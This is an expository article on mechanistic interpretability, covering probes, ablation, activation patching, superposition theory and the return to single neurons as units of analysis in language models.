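# Whether neural representations break down into discrete units, and how to test it

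## What it would mean for a network's internal state to have parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate results called activations, each of which is a long list of numbers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network arrives at its behaviour by studying its activations and the weights that produce them. Much of the field assumes that an activation decomposes into separate parts, which a researcher could name and read one at a time. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a confusing one, because "decompose" covers several claims that can be true or false independently of each other.

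### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the step is:

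new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector of weights by the resulting number and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

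In one sense, then, an activation has parts by construction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls the sum above to show that the stream at any layer equals the initial token vector plus everything that earlier attention and MLP blocks have added. This separates the contributions by source but doesn't establish what any of them represents. The individual numbers in the stream have no special standing either, because someone could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. This doesn't work inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's number separately. Single neurons are therefore better candidates for meaningful units than single entries of the stream.

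### Why reverse engineering begins with decomposition

One way to study a network is to pick a human concept and look for it inside, but this finds only what someone thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. People would do this by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

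The alternative is reverse engineering, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the network was divided into the wrong parts. Decomposition comes first because the other steps need parts to work on, and even a careful description of a part is not much use if that part mixes pieces of different mechanisms.

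The obvious parts are the ones engineers built in: neurons, attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) and layers. Sharkey and colleagues argue that none of these is a natural unit. Many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Some representations seem to spread over several layers, while experiments that edit single layers suggest that a whole layer is too coarse a unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since weakened this case somewhat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that many researchers had adopted to replace neurons. It is probably safest to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *Mechanistic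 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

### Reading, removing and copying

Three kinds of experiment recur in this literature, and a toy network makes them easier to follow. The network takes a description of a coloured shape as input and answers questions about it. At one layer, its activation has four numbers, which stand for red, blue, circle and square. "Red circle" produces (1, 0, 1, 0) and "blue square" produces (0, 1, 0, 1).

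A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains, with labels, to read one property from activations. Here a probe for shape could subtract the fourth number from the third and classify a positive result as a circle. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a readable form, but this conclusion needs a control because a flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything. The usual control is to train the same probe on random labels and check how much more accurate it is when trained on the real ones. Probe accuracy cannot show that the network itself relies on the property. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel from human vision, where an object's category can be decoded from much of the visual system but only some of those signals predict how people categorise objects.

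Ablation means switching something off and watching the output. The crude version sets a neuron to zero or to its average value. A finer version removes only what a probe reads. If the probe's direction is w, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w

For the shape probe, w is (0, 0, 1, −1). Removing the component along w turns both "red circle" and "red square" into (1, 0, ½, ½), which still encodes the colour but not the shape. If the network's answers about shape then drop to chance while its answers about colour stay correct, the network was using the shape information.

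Barez and colleagues score necessity and specificity. Necessity is the fraction of performance that ablation removes, so if accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent, necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours.

Ablation can make a part seem less or more important than it is. When researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, so a head that matters may seem unimportant. An effect can also come from the sudden disruption to the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Even a clear effect doesn't establish what the part does, since many different roles could explain the same loss.

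The third experiment, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher copies one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

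*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation do not, in general, measure the same thing. The effect of patching depends on how much a component differs between two runs, while the effect of ablation depends on how much it contributes in a single run. Suppose three components each contribute 2 when the shape is red and 0 when it is blue, and the network answers "red" whenever the total exceeds 1. Copying any one of them into a "blue" run raises the total from 0 to 2 and flips the answer, so each component is sufficient for "red". Removing any one of them from a "red" run lowers the total from 6 to 4 and leaves the answer unchanged, so no single component is necessary.

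### Five claims that "decompose" runs together

Someone who writes that activations decompose into parts may be asserting any of the following.

1. There is a discrete inventory: a countable stock of separate units from which activations are built.
2. The units take discrete values, such as on and off.
3. The split is unique: only one inventory does the job.
4. The network's own computation uses the units.
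5. The units combine by rules, so that an activation can be parsed, which means recovering which units are present, how strongly, and in what arrangement.

If the first number in the four-number activation records how saturated the red is, a pale red circle gives (0.3, 0, 1, 0). The units are the same as before, but their values are now continuous. Discrete units are easy to confuse with discrete values because theoretical work often uses on-off units for illustration. For example, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) explains its model with a variable that is 1 if an elephant is in the scene and 0 otherwise.

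Now suppose instead that the first two numbers place the colour on a colour wheel, as the cosine and sine of an angle. Any angle is possible, so the set of hues is not countable. Yet each hue, if we call it a unit, is either present or absent, so the values are discrete but the inventory is not. Counting the cosine and sine as the inventory would make the first claim, that the inventory is discrete, true of everything, because any list of four numbers is a weighted sum of four axes. The claim is informative only with a restriction, for example that few units are active at a time, or that each can vary without the others. The cosine and sine fail the second test, since their squares always add up to 1.

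Uniqueness can fail even when the first two claims hold perfectly. In the example of on-off colours and shapes, one inventory contains red, blue, circle and square, with two units active at a time. Another contains red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, with one active at a time. Both have four units and rebuild all four activations without error, and the second is sparser. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) gives a larger version, with three colours and three shapes, in which a method could learn nine memorised combinations where the network has six real units. New data can distinguish the two inventories. A text that mentions a circle of no particular colour might produce (0, 0, 1, 0), which the first inventory can build easily and the second cannot. So whether a split is unique depends on which activations one has looked at and on what counts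 as a different split. Klindt and colleagues aim for recovery up to reordering, meaning that two lists with the same units in a different order count as the same answer.

For the fourth claim, suppose the network only has to name the colour, and its later layers ignore the third and fourth numbers. The shape units still exist, they are on or off, and a probe reads them perfectly, but ablating them doesn't change the output. The colour wheel gives the reverse case. A later layer could compute 0.6 times the cosine plus 0.8 times the sine, which measures how close the colour is to one particular hue. The network would then be using that part of its state, even though that part has no separate units.

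The last claim fails as soon as there are two objects. If the network adds its units, "a red circle and a blue square" and "a red square and a blue circle" both give (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum shows which units are present but not which colour goes with which shape. Conversely, rotations on the colour wheel combine by a rule (a turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 40 makes a turn of 70) without being built from a discrete set of units.

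Since the claims differ, so does the evidence that bears on them.

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete inventory | A fixed list, with few units active at a time, rebuilds new activations so well that the network behaves the same with the rebuilt version in place. | The list keeps growing as the method gets more room, the leftover error has structure, or activations lie along continuous curves. |
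| Discrete values | Strengths cluster at a few levels, and moving each to its nearest level leaves the output unchanged. | Strengths spread out smoothly, and small changes in strength produce matching changes in output. |
| Unique split | Runs with different random seeds, sizes and data arrive at the same units, or a proof applies whose assumptions the network meets. | Two different lists rebuild activations, and predict the results of interventions, equally well. |
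| Use by the network | Ablating or patching a unit changes the predicted behaviour and little else, and does so more than random directions of the same size. | Removing a readable unit changes nothing, even after the researcher has also removed possible backups. |
| Rules of combination | The effects of single units predict the effects of combinations that nobody has tested before. | Each combination has to be learned as a separate case, or different arrangements yield the same activation. |

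People often treat evidence for one of these rows as evidence for another without justification. For example, researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that makes a chat model refuse requests when they add it and stop refusing when they subtract it. This is good evidence for the fourth row. As Barez and colleagues note, it does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

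### The strong feature hypothesis

The usual name for the units is "features", but the word is ambiguous. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list several things it may refer to, including individual neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that it can also mean either the vehicle (the pattern of numbers) or the content (what the pattern represents, such as redness). Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, avoids this second ambiguity by calling the direction an "atom" and using "feature" only for what the direction represents.

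Smith separates two readings of the common statement that networks represent features as directions. On the weak reading, some or many of the features a network uses have an atom. On the strong reading, all or nearly all of them do. People often also assume, without saying so, that each atom means one thing, which a person could understand in isolation. Under the strong feature hypothesis, both the strong reading and this assumption are true, so a long enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model. The hypothesis implies that the network uses a discrete set of atoms, with addition as the basic rule for combining them. It doesn't require discrete values, since an atom can be active to any degree.

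Smith accepts the weak reading and doubts the rest. One objection is that a discrete variable may not correspond to anything in a program's input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, for example, but someone who only looked at which inputs activate the counter would have a hard time working out what it was. The other objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge without storing it in any particular place. A chess program may prefer one move because it came out best in a search through many possible continuations. The program acts on that preference, but it may have no internal variable that holds the reason for it.

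A researcher who hopes to find a worrying representation inside a model needs only the weak reading. Several influential papers have suggested listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous, which requires the strong reading. If some of what the model does doesn't depend on features, checking even a complete list could fail to rule out danger.

The evidence so far favours the weak reading. Barez and colleagues cite as support the success of linear probes, steering along single directions and sparse autoencoders. They also cite a growing number of representations that do not fit the strong reading, which Sharkey and colleagues had already judged false for some models. In a discussion below the essay, Smith suggested a more direct test. If there is a true set of features, a method with enough capacity should at some point settle on it, perhaps with a visible jump as its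 settings change. In 2024 Smith knew of no sign of this, even in toy models.

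## How one vector can hold many concepts, and when it can be split only one way

The network with the coloured shapes had a separate number for each of its units. A language model probably can't do this, because its residual stream has only hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many more people, places, topics and grammatical roles may matter in a text. So if an activation does consist of separate units, many of them have to share the same numbers. Researchers have worked out in some detail when this sharing can be undone, and how it hinders a network that has to compute with the shared numbers.

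### Features as directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, define it by a formula that amounts to

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ

where h(x) is the activation for input x, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input, and wᵢ is the feature's direction, a vector as long as the activation. The strengths can depend on the text in a very complicated way. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear.

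People often use the same name for a second claim, which is about how easily a later layer can read the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the formula above, which describes how the activation is built, linear representation. They call the second claim linear accessibility. It requires every feature to have a probe vector whose dot product with the activation is close to the feature's strength.

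If there are more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and some decoder (any function from the activation back to the features' strengths) must recover every strength to within a chosen tolerance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its strength this accurately, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

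The first condition concerns directions, not neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate why with two features on two neurons. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, so each neuron looks polysemantic. But the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition on their own.

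### Three directions in a plane

The smallest geometric example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each has length 1 and is at 120 degrees to the other two, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. We can read a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation and replacing a negative result with zero, as a simple neuron would.

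| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products | Readings after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its reading equals its strength. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, because each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading. This unwanted effect is called interference, and it can hide a feature completely. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the cut-off sets the second feature's negative reading to zero.

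The reading method in the table fails when two features are active, but the activation still contains the information. A better method can solve for both strengths exactly by using the facts that strengths are never negative and that at most two features are active. The table's other failure occurs when all three features are active at equal strength. The activation is then the same as for an empty input, so no method can tell the two inputs apart.

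Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same arrangement by letting the three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon colour with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If colours can mix at most two of the three, each point represents only one colour, but this rules out salmon and white, which mix all three.

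### When the sparsest split is unique

With more directions than dimensions there are always infinitely many ways to write an activation as a weighted sum. The hope is that only one of them uses few directions. A result from the field of compressed sensing, which goes back to work by David Donoho and Michael Elad in 2003, gives a condition under which this is so. Let all directions have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, meaning the largest dot product when signs are ignored. If a split uses fewer than

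(1 + 1/μ)/2

directions, then it is the unique sparsest one, and every other split of the same activation uses more directions.

To prove this, suppose two different splits give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of directions that sums to zero. In that combination, the other directions have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so there must be at least 1/μ others. The two splits together therefore use at least 1 + 1/μ directions, so if one uses fewer than half that number, the other must use more than half.

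For the three directions in the plane, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the condition covers only splits that use a single direction. It can't be extended to splits that use two if strengths may be negative. The first two directions add up to minus the third, so using the first and second at strength 1 gives the same activation as using the third at strength −1. The two-colour mixtures could be split only one way because negative strengths were forbidden. When μ is 0.1, the limit is 5.5, so any split into five or fewer directions is the unique sparsest one.

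Small overlaps need many dimensions. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is close to 1/√d when features far outnumber dimensions. Keeping every overlap to 0.1 or less therefore takes roughly 100 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a plausible width for a language model, the largest overlap can't fall much below 1/64, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for at most about 32 active features. That limit applies only to this guarantee. Shi and colleagues point out that stronger properties of the directions, which random directions tend to have, support unique recovery with many more active features.

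The condition also assumes that the activation is an exact or nearly exact sum of directions. A more serious assumption is that the dictionary, which is the list of directions, is already known. In the coloured shapes example, the dictionary could be red, blue, circle and square. These directions are at right angles, so μ is 0 and every split is unique. The dictionary could also be red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, each scaled to length 1. Then μ is 0.5, but every activation uses only one direction, so the splits are still unique. Both dictionaries meet the condition, yet they split the same activation into different parts. The theorem shows that the split is unique once the dictionary is fixed, but it doesn't show that the dictionary itself is unique, which is the claim that matters for interpretability.

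### The toy models of 2022

Nothing in this geometry implies that training would ever produce it. The first clear demonstration came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial inputs with n features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezed these n numbers into a shorter vector and then tried to rebuild them:

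h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimised the squared error, with some features weighted more heavily than others. The researchers trained a second model without the ReLU for comparison.

With 20 features and five dimensions, the model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were usually active. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones with some interference, starting with the less important features. At first it put them in antipodal pairs, where one direction is the negative of the other.

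Shi and colleagues show why sparsity matters with a simplified version that has two on-off features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing them as +1 and −1 on the same axis produces an error only when both are on, because they cancel, so the expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.1, sharing the axis reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02, and it gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

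How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. At p = 0.1, a decoder with a ReLU explains 89 percent of the variance in each feature, but the best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are. A linear probe may therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that the activation encodes almost perfectly.

In their two-feature experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The best solution jumped abruptly between ignoring the second feature, giving it the whole dimension, and having both features share the dimension. They compared these jumps to a phase change in physics.

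In a larger model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received. When all directions have length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between the feature's direction and every feature's direction, including its own. A feature in the triangle above gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a shape called a square antiprism. The researchers thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to their model. The lasting finding is that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and a non-linear step can clean up the interference.

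### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to store n features when at most k are active at once, a question the toy models had left open. If any decoder is allowed, an older result from compressed sensing shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. That result's decoder searches all the splits that fit the activation for the one with the smallest total strength, which takes more computation than one layer of a network can do.

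Suppose at most k of n features are active at once, and a single dot product must read each feature to within a fixed error. Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log n dimensions are enough and that on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary, so the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of k. Adding an offset and a ReLU to each dot product does not change this growth rate.

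The proof that this many dimensions suffice uses random directions. Suppose there are a million features, ten are active at full strength, and no reading may be off by more than 0.5. Keeping the overlap between any two directions below 0.05 is enough, since ten interfering features then contribute at most 0.5 in total. Random directions can achieve this in about 22,000 dimensions. A layer can hold a very large number of features as long as few are active at once, because raising the total from a million to a trillion only doubles the number of dimensions, while raising the number of active features from ten to 20 quadruples it.

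Those figures are for the worst possible set of ten features, whose interference all points the same way. Typical inputs cause much less interference. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ball and the Box* that interference from random directions is usually of order √(k/d). With ten active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.05, and the largest error among a million inactive features would be only about 0.26. For on-off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a ReLU readout identifies the active features in every case when their number is at most of order √(d/log n), and in almost every case when they are chosen at random and number up to order d/log n.

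Garg and colleagues also showed that a feature can have two directions, one for writing it into the activation and one for reading it out. For example, if "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), the writing directions overlap heavily, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both features without error because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's writing direction. In higher dimensions, this can work even when all the writing directions are nearly parallel. The two kinds of direction must line up only if both are limited to a length near 1. A good probe for a concept therefore isn't necessarily the direction that the network adds when the concept is present.

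### Features that occur together

The features in the 2022 experiments mostly occurred independently, unlike those in real text. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of ReLU model on passages from Wikipedia. Each input had 10,000 entries, each recording whether a particular common word appeared in the passage. This gave them realistic correlations and a known list of true features.

Interference was useful in this setting. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". This usually makes the reading more accurate, because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance in the month features even though no two of their directions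 were at right angles, so the features were in linear superposition.

Whether a model uses this arrangement depends on how many dimensions it has relative to the number of features. Given twelve artificial features with circular correlations, the ReLU model arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs from six upwards, until at twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. The penalty on large weights that is standard in language model training also favours the correlated arrangement, because that arrangement needs smaller weights overall.

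Unlike the months, most words were in non-linear superposition. A model with 800 dimensions represented 4,073 words this way and the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition. A word counted as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. Some words relied on both mechanisms. The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when the word was presented alone, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", and the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed false alarms in similar passages that did not.

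This makes the idea of separate parts less clear-cut. The reading for "Beatles" is partly inferred from the band members' names, so it doesn't measure one independent component. Correlation also undermines the uniqueness condition, which depends on the largest overlap in the dictionary, because related concepts overlap most and are also most likely to be active together.

### Why computing is harder than storing

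A layer has to produce new features as well as pass existing ones on. Researchers have mostly studied how it does this through the logical AND of two on-off features. One neuron can compute this AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. This is easy with one neuron for each AND, but it is harder to compute more ANDs than there are neurons, with both the inputs and the results in superposition.

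Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a much lower limit on this kind of sharing. Suppose a network design must be able to output any chosen list of M ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are M! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold about M log M bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and N neurons in each has on the order of N² weights, so if the precision per weight is also fixed, N must be at least on the order of √(M log M). Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √M · log M neurons, for inputs with only a few active features.

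N neurons can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features, while the number they can store grows exponentially with N. Doubling the width of a layer roughly squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. If this limit carries over to real models, a network can't compute many more features than it has weights.

The bound applies to networks that must handle every task in a large family, so a network for a single fixed task can be smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction that computes all the pairwise ANDs of its inputs at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. To read a particular AND, one averages the neurons connected to both of its inputs. For on-off inputs that are not themselves in superposition, the number of neurons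 grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The result concerns growth rates, and we can infer little from it about networks of realistic size.

Li and colleagues studied only the reading half of the problem. They gave every AND its own output neuron and asked how wide the stored vector must be. When k is very small compared with the number of inputs n, the required width is a constant times k log n. If the neurons fire above a fixed threshold of 1.5, the constant is 16 when the expected number of wrong outputs must go to zero, and 8 when all outputs need only be correct with high probability. The constants differ because one unlucky reading spoils every AND that uses it, so errors come in clusters. Choosing the best threshold reduces the constants to 4 and 2. Reading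 combinations out of a shared vector therefore takes fairly little width, and the larger requirement in Adler and Shavit's setting comes from the weights needed to specify which combinations to compute.

Small networks sometimes learn to compute this way. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on logical formulas and found that each AND had a code, a set of neurons that all computed it. Different codes shared neurons. They could read the codes directly from the signs of the weights.

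But the outcome depends on the training objective. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. Trained on squared error, it handled half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, with each feature spread over five to seven neurons. An earlier network had seemed to do the same under squared error. The paper reports that later experiments traced that network's advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the features in the task, and that the advantage disappeared when researchers removed the mixing.

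### What the mathematics leaves open

All of these theorems start from specified features and directions, but nobody has a list of either for a trained language model. Discovering the directions is a different problem from recovering strengths when the directions are known, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Other theorems address discovery, but each needs its own assumptions about how the activations arise, and those assumptions are hard to check in a real model.

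The evidence that language models use superposition is indirect. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues, whose toy model predicts that error falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, because the average squared overlap between directions shrinks at that rate. In real language models, error fell roughly as 1/d^0.91. The match is encouraging, but the analysis treated each token as a feature. It also measured overlaps only in the final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, and didn't examine the intermediate layers.

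*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that suitable random networks make every pairwise AND of their inputs approximately readable without any training. So a probe may successfully read such an AND from a trained model even if the model never uses it.

Counting the features that can be recovered from a layer would give more direct evidence. If one decoder could recover more independent features than the layer has dimensions, on new inputs and to a stated accuracy, the layer would be using superposition in the full sense of the definition. Shi and colleagues note that finding many polysemantic neurons or training successful linear probes doesn't establish this, since both could happen in a model that had room for all its features.

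## Single neurons as the units

Neurons are the first candidate units to test because they are built into the network. Each MLP layer of a language model contains thousands of them, and if each stood for one thing, a researcher could interpret the layer directly, without first learning a dictionary. Research on deep networks began by interpreting individual neurons. By 2023 much of the field had given up on this approach for language models, but in 2026 several groups returned to it with better tools.

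### What a gated neuron computes

Most current language models use a more elaborate neuron than the one described earlier. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream x, using a weight vector g (the gate) and a weight vector u (usually called "up"). It passes the first sum through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the second:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. The number a is the neuron's activation. As in the simpler design, the neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is its fixed vector of weights.

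For example, the activation for the coloured shapes lists red, blue, circle and square in that order. Suppose g is (4, −4, 0, 0), which compares red with blue, and u is (0, 0, 1, −1), which compares circle with square.

| Input | g·x | After SiLU | u·x | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 4 | 3.93 | 1 | 3.93 |
| Red square | 4 | 3.93 | −1 | −3.93 |
| Blue circle | −4 | −0.07 | 1 | −0.07 |
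| Blue square | −4 | −0.07 | −1 | 0.07 |

The neuron adds almost 4w for a red circle, subtracts the same amount for a red square, and does very little for blue shapes. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe each one separately. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. In the last row, two negative sums multiply to a small positive activation, so a weak positive activation can come from an input unrelated to the neuron's main positive role.

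Neurons have two advantages over other candidate units. First, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing singles out the individual entries of the residual stream. Second, each neuron can only write multiples of one fixed vector, and the context determines the size and sign of the multiple. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". They then test neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text.

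### Firing, writing and making a difference

Researchers can find out what makes a neuron fire by collecting the texts on which its activation a is largest. They can study what it writes by interpreting w, for example by working out which words w makes more likely. To measure how much the output depends on the neuron, they can ablate it and observe how the output changes.

A neuron contributes approximately a × (w·s) to an output, where s is the output's sensitivity to each number in the stream. The text determines a, the weights determine w, and s depends on everything the later layers do with the stream.

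Judging a neuron by what activates it and judging it by what it writes can lead to different conclusions about whether it has a single function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the texts that activate it would find hacking software and the New Testament, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it adds the same name in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

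Conversely, a neuron could fire on one clear kind of text while w promotes two unrelated words. And a neuron that is easy to describe in both respects may still make no difference to the model's output, because later layers don't use w or because other neurons add much the same thing. A score for one of these three properties is weak evidence about the other two, and the studies for and against neurons as the units have mostly measured different properties.

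### How the field turned away from neurons

The best-known evidence against treating single neurons as the units comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that early interpretability researchers usually studied. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who was one of those researchers and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, recalls in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that almost no neuron in the network's last layer was easy to interpret.

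In 2020 Chris Olah, Cammarata and others offered an explanation in the article *Zoom In*. They showed a circuit in which a car detector passed its signal to neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They inferred that the network was storing the car signal across the dog neurons, where nothing would interfere with it, and that later neurons would read it back out. This was the original example of superposition, two years before toy models made the idea precise.

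If networks did this routinely, neurons would be a poor place to start. A researcher who knows what each neuron represents may be able to work out a network's algorithm from the connections between neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that this becomes much harder when the best description of a neuron is a list of unrelated concepts, because the researcher must first transform the activations into something easier to interpret.

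Two studies in 2023 seemed to confirm the problem for language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers studied a small one-layer model. A human rater scored how well an interpretation fitted individual neurons, on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in the older GPT-2, and then to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

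Both scores mainly reflect whether someone could describe what makes a neuron fire, and neither measures how much the model's output depends on that neuron. A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, or that the rater or the describing model failed to find one. A one-layer model is also unusual, since its only MLP layer has to do all the computation that a larger model spreads over dozens.

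### Small circuits made of neurons

The return to neurons began with tests of how much a model's behavior depends on them. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which "does" is right and "do" is wrong, and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate every neuron's influence and 40 new pairs to test the result.

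The test keeps the most influential neurons and fixes all the others at their average activation. If m is the score difference, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

We calculate a second measure, completeness, with the same formula, but ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. If the circuit alone gives a 3.8-point difference, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model gives a 0.2-point difference, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

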